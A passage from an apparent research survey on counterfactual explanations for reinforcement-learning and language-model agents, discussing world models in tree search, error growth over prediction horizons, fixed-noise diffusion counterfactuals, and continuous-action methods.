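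The group without generated images had nothing to compare the snapshots with. An ordinary picture of the training layout might have helped just as much, but Singh and colleagues didn't test this. They also don't report how often the agent would take the desired action in the generated states, or how many of these states were realistic. The study shows that people can use such images to find a change in the environment, but not that the images are valid counterfactuals.

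The method probably works less well for rare actions. Singh and colleagues write that the reverse model depends on what the agent explored during training, and that world models tend to lose information about parts of the environment that don't matter to the policy. They suggest having the agent explore more widely.

### A learned simulator inside a tree search

A forward world model could also replace the simulator in RACCER. The search would expand a node by using the model to predict the next state after each action, then query the agent as usual. This would remove the need for a simulator that can return to the middle of a game, because the model can take any state as input. It might also be much faster in environments that are slow to simulate, such as highway driving. No published work appears to have used a world model this way to find counterfactual states.

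Such a search would lose the guarantee of realism, and its errors would grow with depth, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. Suppose every prediction adds an error of at most ε, and the model multiplies an existing error by at most L. After k actions, the error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

With ε = 0.01 on features that run from 0 to 1, the limits are as follows.

| | 5 actions | 20 actions |
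|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| L = 1.2 | 0.07 | 1.87 |

A limit of 1.87 is larger than the whole range of a feature, so it rules nothing out. A horizon of 5 would therefore be much safer than one of 20.

The search would also select for the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly deleted the wall in 1% of its predictions, a search of 1,800 nodes would contain about 18 such boards. The agent might shoot on many of them, and any of those that were one step from the original board would look like excellent answers.

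A program could catch most of these by replaying only the returned path in the real simulator. In highway driving, ten runs of five actions each would take about three seconds, while a full search with RACCER-Advance took more than eight minutes. But the replay still requires a simulator that can return to the original state.

### Keeping chance fixed

The best measurements of a learned model's counterfactuals come from *Look Back*, in which Kim, Abbasov and colleagues used counterfactuals to train agents rather than explain their behavior. When an agent does well, it may have chosen a good action or just been lucky. They aim to separate the two by predicting what would have happened if the agent had acted differently but had the same luck.

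In Chrome Dino, which obstacles appear is random. The diffusion model generates the next frame from random noise. If the dinosaur stood still, the method works backwards from the real frame to the noise that would have produced it, then generates a new frame from the same noise with the action changed to a jump. An ordinary world model draws new noise instead, so it may also change the obstacles.

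| | Same noise | New noise |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real images (FID, lower is better) | 15.94 | 37.72 |
| Change to the obstacles (lower is better) | 2.34 | 9.57 |
| Requested action visible in the frame (F1, higher is better) | 0.999 | 0.993 |

Keeping the noise made the frames more realistic and left the obstacles much closer to the original. But FID compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, so it doesn't show whether any single frame obeys the game's rules.

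Kim and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the model's error in predicting an agent's total reward. The bound is proportional to the number of remaining steps, so doubling the steps requires four times as much training data to keep the bound the same. The bound is also larger for inputs that were rare in training, and a search for an unusual action is likely to involve such inputs. The proof covers models trained on pairs of outcomes generated with the same randomness, so it doesn't cover the Dino model, which was trained without such pairs.

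Explanation also requires more of the model than training does. Several accounts of how chance works can fit the same recordings but disagree about what would have happened in a particular episode. Kim and colleagues prove that any of these accounts gives an unbiased training signal if the model reproduces it exactly, but a user asking about a particular episode needs an answer based on the correct one.

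*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that no amount of recorded data alone can determine what would have happened under a different action. It also gives a correction that works for many physical systems over short times. The correction starts with the observed outcome, adds the model's prediction for the alternative action, and subtracts its prediction for the action taken. Suppose a model predicts that a boat will travel 10 meters with one action and 8 with another, but the boat takes the first action and travels only 7 meters because of a hidden current. The estimate for the second action is then 7 + 8 − 10 = 5 meters. On four simulators, the correction raised the share of variation that the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%.

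A model that keeps chance events fixed would suit ACTER, because its validity test also keeps them fixed. RACCER would still need a model that samples new chance events to estimate stochastic certainty.

### Continuous actions, larger simulators and language models

When actions can take any value in a range, the published methods change the agent's actions rather than the state. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Zhang and Feng train a new policy on recorded episodes. The policy's reward is the usual one minus a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. In one example, the policy changes a diabetes patient's insulin doses over an hour and raises the total reward from 12.8 to 13.7.

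This method trains once, as a generator does, but every state it returns comes from the simulator. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, it found a better sequence for 81% of the test episodes, compared with 61% for running the original policy again. The test set had only 12 episodes. The user can learn from the result what would have worked better, but not when the agent would have chosen differently. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a similar approach for control tasks, in which the user can ask what would happen if the agent kept to another action for some time. Nobody appears to have tested Gajcin's suggestion that a search for counterfactual states could accept a range of values as the target action.

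Work with traffic simulators mostly concerns outcomes. To test driving systems, *CounterScene* (2026) uses a diffusion world model to find the road user whose behavior keeps a scene safe, then changes that behavior just enough to make the scene dangerous. Its target is a dangerous situation, not an action of the agent. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) is closer to RACCER because it uses simulation runs to find counterfactuals. It measures how valid and how close they are when limited to 100 to 300 runs, in environments with 15 to 19 obstacles.

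For language model agents, researchers have mainly studied what the agent would do if its situation changed. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a method that edits the user's request, then generates the agent's new actions and runs them in a simulator. Adapting this method to search for a state in which the agent takes a chosen action would require a different validity test, because the same output can mean different things in different states. In an example from *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), option 2 means hiding from a bear in one scene and facing a lion in another, so a test that checked only for option 2 would treat a cautious action and a courageous one as the same.

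Small edits to the state may also have no effect. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports that changing the list of actions available to a web agent did not change its choice if the chosen element also appeared in the agent's history. An edit would have to change the list and the history consistently, and no published method appears to do this when searching for counterfactual states.
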